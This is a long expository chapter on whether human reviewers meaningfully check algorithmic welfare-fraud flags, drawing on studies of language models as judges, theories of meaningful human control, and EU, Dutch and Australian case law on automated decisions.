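The arguments so far compare a flawed machine with an attentive person, but real decision-makers are less reliable than that. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the order of the evidence and requests for an interim view can influence even judges in criminal cases. The parent's reviewer may reach a different result if she reads about the cash deposits before the letter from the refuge rather than after it.

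Judges also differ from one another. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared 123 retired judges with GPT, Gemini and Claude models on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The judges' sentences varied significantly more than the models' did. The models also came closer to the judges' average sentence than individual judges did, which the article takes as a sign that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately. That conclusion goes too far, because a program that printed the average sentence for each case without reading the file would have matched it perfectly. The variation among judges is still a real problem, because a defendant's years in prison should not depend on which judge hears the case.

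Researchers were already comparing human and statistical prediction in 1943, when the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published a study of 162 college freshmen. An equation predicted the students' first-quarter grades slightly better than the university's counsellors did. The equation used two variables, the student's high school rank and score on a college aptitude test. The counsellors knew both figures and also had an interviewer's notes, further tests of aptitude, achievement, vocation and personality, and their own impressions of the student.

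The two variables accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in the students' actual grades, but 49 per cent of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors had given the two variables too much weight and had made no systematic use of anything else they knew. This is a problem for the argument from individual justice, which assumes that a person who can see the particulars will use them well.

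Later studies in health care, employment and criminal justice produced similar results. For example, Conrad and Satter found that an equation using two test scores predicted who would succeed at a naval school for electricians more accurately than interviewers who had the same scores, the trainees' histories and an interview.

But Sarbin's study does not show that an equation should decide anything. He predicted a single number that anybody could look up a few months later, and he recognised that grades were an imperfect measure of academic achievement. A welfare office typically learns the truth only about the claims it investigates, so it cannot check its tool nearly as well. The counsellors also had nothing to weigh, since they only had to predict how a student would do and nobody asked them whether a student with poor prospects should lose his place.

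In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq finds no justification for a general right to a human decision in accuracy across the population, in people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, in the complaint that machine decisions lack reasoning or attention to the individual, or in harm to third parties. Where machine decisions are technically feasible, he would usually give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated one instead, because he thinks it would better protect them against unfair procedure, intrusions on privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a fraud-risk score is calibrated if predicted risks match actual rates, so that about a quarter of the claims given a 25 per cent risk are fraudulent.

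This argument has considerable merit. In the office described earlier, the tool wrongly flags 490 honest claimants. A right to a human decision gives each of them a review by someone who may be tired or prejudiced, while a right to a better tool could spare most of them the accusation. But calibration does not determine whether the office may stop the parent's money when there is a one-in-four chance that the flag is correct. He would also find a right to a better tool hard to enforce alone, because proving poor calibration takes data on thousands of claims, which only the office holds. The two rights are compatible, and he would be better off with both.

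### Language models in the judge's seat

Although an equation like Sarbin's cannot weigh a family's home against public money, a language model can at least write out such a weighing, and we then need to ask how good it is.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that an earlier study had given to 31 American federal judges. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model, and repeatedly rewording the instructions did not make the model behave like a judge.

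Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same rigidity on a larger scale, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The laypeople, lawyers and judges in the study balanced the two.

All these models are now out of date, so their results do not establish how current ones behave, but the next generation was still rigid. In a later experiment that Posner described in his lecture, participants played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer every time, even where the law left room for discretion. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, though some of those "mistakes"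 may have been legitimate uses of the discretion that a flexible standard allows.

A formalist machine would not necessarily treat the parent harshly. His rent is legally relevant because proportionality requires the office to consider how badly the suspension would hurt him, so a machine that followed the law faithfully would have to take the rent into account. In the war crimes appeal, by contrast, the defendant's likeable character was legally irrelevant, so a model that ignored it was following the law. The important question is whether current models give circumstances like the parent's enough weight.

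*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three versions of the judgment: the one the court had reached, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and an ungrounded one that argued from the story without proper legal support. The researchers then gave 128 of the cases to different models, without the court's decision, and recorded which version each model's outcome most resembled.

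| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid version | Closest to the ungrounded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |

The first four models, all commercial, failed to match the court's version 53 times in total, and in 39 of those cases their outcome was closest to the rigid version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which anyone can download and run, erred more often, and mostly in the other direction. A welfare office that wanted to keep confidential files on its own computers might well use a downloadable model like this.

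The commercial models' scores are impressive, and perhaps suspiciously high. GPT-5.6 matched the court's exact sentence in 85 per cent of the cases, and it would be surprising if two human judges agreed so often. The researchers changed the participants' names, but they built the benchmark from cases whose recordings were already public, so a model may have been trained on some of them. The score also depends only on outcomes, so a model can score well even if the court would have rejected its reasons.

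Raina and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's reasoning about proportionality, using judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. In these judgments, the Court works through four steps, from whether there was an interference to whether it was proportionate. The researchers gave the model the facts and the relevant national law, and three senior law students compared its analysis with the Court's. The model almost always included all four steps, even without instructions to do so. The researchers judged its analyses complete in structure but shallow in substance, although the students' marks for thoroughness averaged between 4 and 4.5 out of 5, depending on the instructions. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 17 or 18 of the 22 cases, but answering "violation" every time would have been correct in 17.

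These cases are too few to establish much, but they suggest how easily a well-structured draft can mislead. *404 Justice Not Found* (Paar, 2026) argues that AI cannot effectively take over the role of judges, but begins by observing that AI already sounds like a judge. An office that saw all the right headings in a draft decision could easily believe that a person or an AI had done the weighing.

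*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 language models and to human participants. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones, but they were more uniform, occasionally turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule, and tended to favour governments and corporations more than the participants' answers did. This last weakness matters particularly to the parent, whose opponent is a public authority.

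Consistency is usually good in a public office, but it makes a shared bias worse. A parent whose case goes to a harsh human reviewer may get a milder one on appeal. If the office and the appeal body use the same model, its bias towards the government counts against him both times, and against every other parent too.

### If the machine reasoned well

Some of these weaknesses may disappear. The office might eventually acquire a model that telephones the parent, asks who the second adult is, understands why the sister cannot give her real address, and rates the harm to the family as a good judge would. If human reviewers wrongly suspended 10 per cent of the 490 honest claimants whom the scoring tool flags, and the model only 2 per cent, 49 honest households would lose their income under the reviewers and about 10 under the model. These figures, like all the numbers in this case, are invented.

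The argument from individual justice depended on machines overlooking facts that people see. In that office, the machine would be the one that noticed the sister, so the argument would support using the machine. Binns's stricter ideal, which rules out generalising from earlier cases, might still exclude the machine, but only for reasons that would also exclude an experienced reviewer. The objection that a model's stated reasons are not its real ones would also no longer hold if researchers found a way to make them match.

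The rest of answerability would still be needed. About 10 honest households would still have lost their money, and each would need to reach a person who could listen, restore the payment before the rent was due, and answer for a refusal. The office therefore needs capable officials who can reverse the machine's decisions, though it may not need an official to make every decision first.

The argument from value choice would also survive, and would apply mainly to the council. Somebody has to decide whether the office prevents enough fraud to justify 10 wrongful suspensions. A machine that reasoned superbly could set out the considerations on both sides, but it would have no mandate to decide for the city, whereas councillors have that mandate and voters can remove them.

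Role reversal is the most demanding argument, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson mean it to hold even if machines become better by every measure of consequences. It would therefore keep the human reviewers even though 39 more honest households would be left without an income. One can imagine accepting worse outcomes in a murder trial, where a community condemns one of its own members, but they are much harder to accept in a welfare office, where the people harmed are the ones whose equal standing the argument is supposed to protect.

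The parent's actual office is far from this position. It has a score of 87, two grounds for suspicion and no field for recording a sister in a refuge, so somebody has to find out about her as well as answer for the decision. Replacing the reviewer with one of today's language models would be risky, because the office can infer little from models' success in sentencing criminals about how one would treat a family on benefits. To find out, it would have to compare the model's decisions with those of people who had weighed the same claims themselves, which it can do only while it still employs people who know how to weigh them.

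## What separates real reasoning from a rubber stamp?

Suppose three reviewers in the welfare office each receive the same forty claims, and the AI tool recommends suspending payment on all of them. Ilse opens every file, compares the bank statements with the address register, reads what the claimant sent in, and concludes each time that suspension is justified. Marek clicks "confirm" forty times without opening anything. Dana also accepts every recommendation on sight, then searches each file for supporting material and writes half a page of clear, accurate reasons.

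All three reach the same forty decisions. An auditor could not distinguish Ilse from Marek by their decisions alone, or from Dana by their letters to the claimants alone. But only Ilse has reasoned about the claims. Although Dana does much more work than Marek, both are rubber stamps because they would have approved whatever the facts were.

### Would other facts have changed the decision?

To find out whether someone reasoned about a case, one has to ask whether the decision would have differed if the relevant facts had differed. Suppose the parent's file also held a letter from the refuge confirming his sister's story, and the tool's output stayed the same. Ilse would now keep paying him. Marek would still suspend the payment, because he never sees the letter. Dana would suspend it too, and would either leave the letter out of her reasons or add a sentence on why it is unconvincing.

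The tool's output has to stay fixed while the facts change. If the cash deposits disappeared from the bank records, the parent's score might fall to 40, the tool would no longer recommend suspension, and Marek would confirm that as well. His decisions do follow the facts, but only those in the tool's data. A reviewer who dismisses every flag out of sympathy also fails the test, because proof of a 9,000-euro fraud would not change her decision. A reviewer who would stop the parent's money because he was rude on the telephone is responding to him, but to something that should not affect the decision.

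Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turn this idea into a general condition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the debate about autonomous weapons but mean their account to apply more widely. They argue that a system of people and machines is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. They call this tracking, a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

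Their example is a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. A viewer goes to make coffee. It starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and turns off the television, sure that Federer has won. The live match resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he doesn't know who won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Marek is in this position whenever the tool happens to be right.

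A good record doesn't prove tracking either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Ilse could have the same fault. If she has been suspending everyone who pays in cash, her forty decisions were correct only because none of that week's honest claimants paid in cash.

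Nobody responds correctly to every possible change in the facts, so the condition needs a threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the threshold vary with the stakes, and would expect a care robot to respond to a person's distress more reliably than a robot in a shop. They also stress that someone can have control and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it, which is why she is guilty. In the welfare office, the proportionality test determines which reasons are relevant.

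### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs six things to pass the counterfactual test: knowledge of the tool's limits, access to facts the tool did not use, time, authority to depart from the output, independence from pressure, and willingness to change their mind based on the evidence in the file. Review can fail if even one is missing.

Suppose a reviewer has everything she needs except knowledge of the tool. She reads the refuge letter carefully, but believes that a score of 87 means an 87 per cent chance of fraud, when only about a quarter of the office's flags are correct. If an honest claimant is ten times as likely as a fraudulent one to produce such a letter, it should lower the chance of fraud from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. Her reasoning is sound, but because she wrongly starts from 87 per cent, the letter lowers her estimate only to about 40 per cent, and she suspends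 the payment.

Another reviewer understands the score but sees only the screen, which shows two grounds for suspicion and the records behind them. However hard she thinks, she can only review the tool's own data, which don't include the sister. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, observe that officials often have no practical way to start an investigation afresh and search every database by hand. Even where they could, the extra work would discourage them from doing it except in rare cases. An outsider may call the result bias, but Galetta and Hofmann think that from inside the administration it can look more like pressure from the procedure.

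A reviewer with ninety seconds per file never reaches the refuge letter on page fourteen. The time needed depends on the person, since somebody who has seen many such letters may recognise one in ten seconds, but everyone needs some minimum. The political scientist Ben Wagner, in an article discussed below, cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

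The reviewer may lack authority even in an office that does everything else well. She reads the letter and believes it, but only the fraud unit can lift a flag, which takes three weeks. The decision stays the same whatever she concludes from the facts. In 2026 the Australian Senate passed a bill to prevent this in aged care, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The bill requires the government's assessment tool to support assessors' professional judgment, not replace it. The lower house had not yet passed the bill when iTnews reported.

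A reviewer may also have authority but be afraid to use it. Suppose her team leader questions every override at the weekly meeting but never asks about a suspension, and her contract ends in March. She believes the letter but suspends the payment to be safe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an agoraphobic who knows he should go out and help someone in the street but cannot bring himself to do it. The reviewer is like him, except that the office caused her fear. Crick quotes the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights as saying that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to have the information and independence to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

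Dana lacks only the last requirement. She has the file, the time and the authority, knows how often the flags are wrong, and fears nobody. But she made up her mind when she saw the recommendation, and she reads the refuge letter as one more trick. This failure is the hardest to detect, and no manager can fix it with a larger budget or a new rule about overrides.

### Somebody has to understand the tool

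Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a second condition to tracking, which they call tracing. It comes from the way we treat a drunk driver. He cannot control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving. For a system that involves many people, they require that at least one person who designs or uses it understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may rightly hold her to account for it.

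The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together, the two groups know everything that matters, but nobody is in control. The same happens in the welfare office if the head of department trusts the flags and only the data team knows how often they are wrong.

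Tracing responsibility can also lead past the reviewer to someone else. Before taking over a cockpit, a pilot has a duty to check that its systems will let him do what he ought to do. He is responsible for what follows if he could have found the problem and didn't look, but the engineers are responsible if they made it impossible to find. By the same reasoning, the reviewer with ninety seconds per file should protest. If she has done so and the office has ignored her, whoever set that limit bears most of the blame for a wrong suspension.

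Neither condition requires a human at the last step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expressly allow a system to track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's, so their account doesn't prove that a reviewer must weigh the parent's claim. The case for that rests on the arguments from individual justice and answerability. But if the office tells the parent that a reviewer has weighed his claim, the decision has to depend on her assessment of the facts.

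### How the law expresses the same demand

Administrative law had versions of this demand long before welfare offices automated their decisions. One is the duty to give reasons, which Article 41 of the EU Charter imposes on the Union's own administration and many national laws impose on national authorities. Galetta and Hofmann regard detailed reasons, especially about the information and data behind a decision, as a precondition for any human review of it.

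The duty to give reasons used to expose Marek, who has none to write, but software can now draft his letters for him. The duty is less effective against Dana. An appeal body can still test her reasons, but they are not evidence that she was ever open to another result.

Dana fails the counterfactual test because nothing she came across while writing her reasons could have changed the outcome. Writing them after she had decided would not by itself have made her fail, since many people reach a conclusion quickly and test it by trying to defend it. If she had tried to explain away the refuge letter, found that she couldn't, and restored the payment, she would have passed.

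English law and the systems derived from it also forbid officials to "fetter" a discretion given to them by statute, which means binding themselves in advance to decide every case the same way. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, at about £20 each, and applied for investment grants. The ministry refused because its policy was to pay nothing for items that cost less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid had no objection to a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided that the authority was always willing to listen to anyone "with something new to say".

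If the statute left the choice to reviewers, an office that told them to suspend every claim with a score above 80 would break this rule. Marek has received no such instruction, but he does the same out of habit. The parent has no more chance of being heard than under a written policy, and Marek's conduct is harder to challenge because there is no policy to point to.

### Can there be a decision if nobody decided?

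The Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised a more basic question. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly 335,000 in interest that he had asked the office to waive. An officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015 as a payout figure that included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest.

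All three judges thought Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and that the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. The officer had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so large a sum.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. In his view, whether there is a decision depends on the agency's normal practices and on how the world at large would understand what it did. He reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter, got it back with an error, and signed it unread, the office could not have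 disowned it. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* records that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

The majority's requirement hurt the person who had trusted an official letter, even though it sounds like a defence of human reasoning. It also demands rather little reasoning. The trial judge had spoken of deliberation, assessment or analysis, and Marek does none of these. Under the majority's shorter formula, though, when Marek clicks he arguably reaches the conclusion that the payment should stop.

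Kerr's approach would serve the parent better. He distinguished a decision from a purported decision, which looks valid and has practical effects until a court sets it aside. If Marek stops the parent's money, the office should not be able to escape a challenge by arguing that nobody really made a decision. The court should instead treat the absence of any thought as a reason to set the suspension aside. Parliament could settle this by statute, but Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced that September, would create the first mandatory framework.

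### Looking human and being human

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system quasi-automated if it would be fully automatic except for a person who rubber-stamps its results, which describes Marek's arrangement. Five of his seven signs of quasi-automation overlap with the requirements above: too little time, weak qualifications, poor support, missing information, and no real power to change the outcome. The other two concern whether the person has to adapt to the system or the system to the person, and how much liability she carries, since heavy liability combined with little power marks her as a liability sponge.

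One of Wagner's cases concerns police officers who search air passengers after software has picked them out from booking records and social media. In theory the officers can ignore a tip, but Wagner thinks it very unlikely that they do, partly because every search also tests the software, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to the police. His evidence is thin and comes largely from conversations with people who know the field. If he is right, the officers are personally responsible for choices that the software has in effect made.

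Wagner also expects a person with real power to disagree with the machine regularly. A low rate of disagreement works well as a warning sign when the tool's error rate is known. If a quarter of flags are correct, the chance that five random flags are all correct is about one in a thousand, so forty approvals in a row should alarm the head of department, even if Ilse made them. But the rate of disagreement doesn't show whether a reviewer reasoned. A careful reviewer would nearly always agree with a tool that was right 99 times in 100, while someone who rejected every tenth output to look independent would appear to disagree often enough without having considered a single claim.

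People outside the office have even less evidence to judge by. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, therefore separate whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. They count someone as in the loop only if she has meaningful influence over particular cases, a stricter definition than Crootof, Kaminski and Price's. The two questions give four combinations. The names below come from the paper, and the welfare examples are invented.

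| | A person can affect the result | No person can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to decide** | Manifest humanity: Ilse weighs the claim and signs the letter | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk signs the letter but cannot change it |
| **No person appears to decide** | Faux automation: the letter blames "the system", but a clerk chose whom to suspend | Full automation: the software suspends the payment and the letter makes this clear |

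A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. *Strange Loops* describes a human equivalent, a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because his insurance card is on his phone rather than on paper. She has no authority to make an exception, though she may be sympathetic and a moving speech might seem worth trying.

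Marek doesn't quite fit the table. He belongs on the left because his job gives him the power to change the result, but he never uses it, so in practice he belongs on the right. The effect on the parent is the same as if Marek lacked that power. The parent may spend three of his six days writing to an official who will not read the letter, when he could have gone straight to an appeal body. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also point to a public harm, because citizens can hardly debate whether they want software to suspend benefits if they believe that officials are doing it.

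### Is the standard too high?

Officials decided by routine long before they had AI tools. A clerk who handles her three-hundredth change of address does not deliberate over it, and nobody thinks this wrongs the applicant. If real reasoning means an hour of fresh thought on every file, most human decisions don't qualify, and it seems unfair to apply that standard only to people who use software.

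But the counterfactual test allows routine. A reviewer who settles ordinary claims in two minutes passes it if she would stop at the refuge letter. Lord Reid asked more or less the same of the ministry. The test applies equally to offices without computers. The clerk at the motor vehicle office fails it using only a rule book, and if many traditional offices would fail too, that is a reason to criticize those offices.

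A better objection is that proper assessments take too much staff time. If the tool flags 650 claims and each assessment takes half an hour, the office needs 325 hours, about two months of one person's work. It can reduce this by matching the effort to how seriously each measure interferes with the parent's rights. A request for documents is a light burden, so the office could send one to all 650 claimants under a fixed rule that the council has approved. If the replies clear up most of the flags and the office still wants to suspend 100 payments, assessing those properly takes 50 hours, which is not much time for decisions that would stop the income of 100 households.

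Such a division works only if the office can tell which steps are routine, and Galetta and Hofmann doubt that anyone can do this cleanly. Much of what looks like mechanical application depends on how someone has interpreted an open term in the law. The parent's sister is on the register and has a key but sleeps somewhere else, so a database can't settle whether she belongs to his household. A person has to decide what "household" means before anyone can say whether the tool was right.

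## What does the law require of the human?

If Marek stops the parent's benefit without opening the file, the welfare office probably breaks EU data protection law, even though an official has confirmed the suspension. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Europe's data protection authorities cite the denial of child or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. Whether the suspension is lawful therefore depends largely on whether Marek's click makes it a human decision.

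### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition in principle. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the individual does not have to invoke it. This helps the parent, who may never learn that a tool flagged his claim.

*SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, by another law firm, TLT, lists three exceptions that allow an organisation to leave a decision to software. Doing so must be necessary for a contract with the person, have the person's explicit consent, or be allowed by EU or national law. The parent has no contract with the office, and his consent would hardly be free while the office controls his income. The office would therefore need a statute, which would have to include safeguards for him. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person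 can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The GDPR provides for human involvement at two points. A person who takes part before the decision is made can take the case out of Article 22. A person who intervenes afterwards protects someone about whom software has already made a lawful decision under an exception. If no exception applies, the chance to complain to an official later does not make an automated suspension lawful.

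In guidelines revised in February 2018, the European authorities state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities give the example of an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result, which describes Marek well. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the same authorities can investigate and fine organisations.

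### When the score is the decision

A bank refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had given her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It told her the result and the outlines of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. According to TLT, SCHUFA also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting her application.

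The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that an agency that automatically calculates a person's score makes an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on that score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, identifies two arguments in the judgment. The first rests on the German court's report that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The second is that people would otherwise lose protection under the GDPR, which entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman this information, and the bank would have owed her an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA reached the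 score.

Dutch ministers applied this to public bodies in a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament. They explained that a decision which depends mainly on an automatically generated probability falls under Article 22 even if a human formally takes it. The welfare office produces its own scores, whereas the bank got its score from SCHUFA, but the parent needs just as much protection from human review that is only a formality.

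The factual argument creates a difficulty for Ilse, who also approved all forty suspensions. The Court relied on a pattern of results, which would be the same whether the bank's staff looked only at the score or examined each application and found nothing to outweigh it. "Draws strongly" could mean that the results follow the score, or that the people deciding base their reasoning on it. The second reading is better, because under the first, a more accurate tool would make careful reviewers legally irrelevant. The Court did not have to choose, because it accepted the German court's description of the bank's practice. An office whose reviewers confirm nearly every flag should still expect to have to prove that they considered the cases.

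According to the South African law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the German judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption covered SCHUFA's scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

### What counts as an explanation

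In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what such explanations must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

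The welfare office could meet this standard by telling the parent, for example, that his score would have been 62 without the three cash deposits. He would then know to explain the deposits. This applies to the tool the same counterfactual question that separates Ilse from Marek. But he couldn't tell from the answer whether a reviewer would have reacted to his explanation.

*Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by Hogan Lovells, summarises draft guidelines from the Dutch data protection authority. Under these guidelines, an explanation of an automated decision should enable people to check whether the data are accurate and lawfully processed, and to exercise their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

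The GDPR guarantees information about a tool's logic only where Article 22 applies. If Ilse genuinely decides his claim, the parent is better protected against the tool but loses this guarantee. He can still demand a copy of his data, and national law may entitle him to reasons, but those would be Ilse's reasons and might explain little about the 87.

### Passenger records

The Court gave its most detailed description of a reviewer's task in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), its June 2022 judgment on air passenger records. Under an EU directive, national units compare these records with databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

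An official must review every match individually by non-automated means before the unit passes it on. The Court had a strong reason to require this, since at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches. States must give reviewers clear and precise rules with objective criteria. The reviewer must check whether the person may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the automated result is discriminatory, and must keep a record so that others can check the review. The unit may not pass on the match if the reviewer finds nothing that raises a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software reach different results, the reviewer's takes precedence.

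The Court also excluded self-learning systems that could change their assessment criteria without human intervention. It feared that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had matched a passenger, which would keep the passenger from challenging the match effectively in court. Without that explanation, a reviewer couldn't check the reason for the match either.

Marek reviews nothing, so he would fail these duties if they were applied literally. They bind passenger information units, not welfare offices. But the Court derived them from the rights to privacy, equal treatment and an effective remedy, which the parent can also invoke if EU law governs the case.

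### The Dutch authority's criteria

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has gone further than the European guidelines in saying what an organisation should do. It consulted on a draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) in March and April 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. The authority wrote in its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that intervention must contribute to the decision and not just be symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

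*Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) summarises the final guidance on people, technology and design, process, and governance. Reviewers must understand AI well enough and consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The interface should present data in context and counteract automation bias. The process must involve reviewers at the right time and give them a manageable workload and real power to override the output. The organisation should write down its policy, train its staff and monitor figures such as the override rate.

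These criteria cover most of what the previous section said a reviewer needs: time, authority, knowledge of the tool and access to other facts. Willingness to change one's mind is harder to put into a policy document. The authority came close in the draft, where it argued, according to PPC Land, that reviewers must have the power to overrule an output and must use it when warranted. Someone still has to re-examine the facts of the case to establish when overruling was warranted.

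The guidance is practical advice, not a binding rule. The authority also left open when the result of a process counts as a "decision", which was the question in SCHUFA. It had partly answered that question for tools that select people for investigation in an advisory opinion of October 2024. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may make automated risk selections without specific legislation, under certain conditions. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, the selection may be used only to establish whether officials need to act, for example by making enquiries. Any consequences for the person must wait for meaningful human intervention. The authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a later letter to the tax office, adds that the public body must have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination,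 and must keep checking for it.

The welfare office could therefore use a flag to decide whose file to open, but not to stop a payment. Even this division is hard to maintain in practice. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, recorded three serious concerns that the authority had raised about the tax office's selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax office could not yet show that it did.

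### Uber in the courts and before the regulator

The main European test of token human involvement is a case against the ride-hailing company Uber. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud sued in Amsterdam. Uber replied that a specialist team of employees had examined the software's signals before closing any account, and the district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the human involvement was little more than "a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

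The Court of Appeal reached this result without having to determine what anyone was thinking. Uber said that people had made the decisions, so it had to provide evidence of this, and it provided too little. An office that employs Marek would have the same problem, as would one that employs Ilse but keeps no record of what she does.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in a much larger case, announced on 21 August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers had complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, and the Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings,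 and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, attributes the finding of unlawful automated decision-making to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent closure. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since low ratings led it to deactivate only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. In a statement that the Italian news site Key4biz quotes in *Uber multata per quasi un miliardo di dollari in Olanda*, Uber claims that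 the investigation concerned policies it abandoned years ago. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

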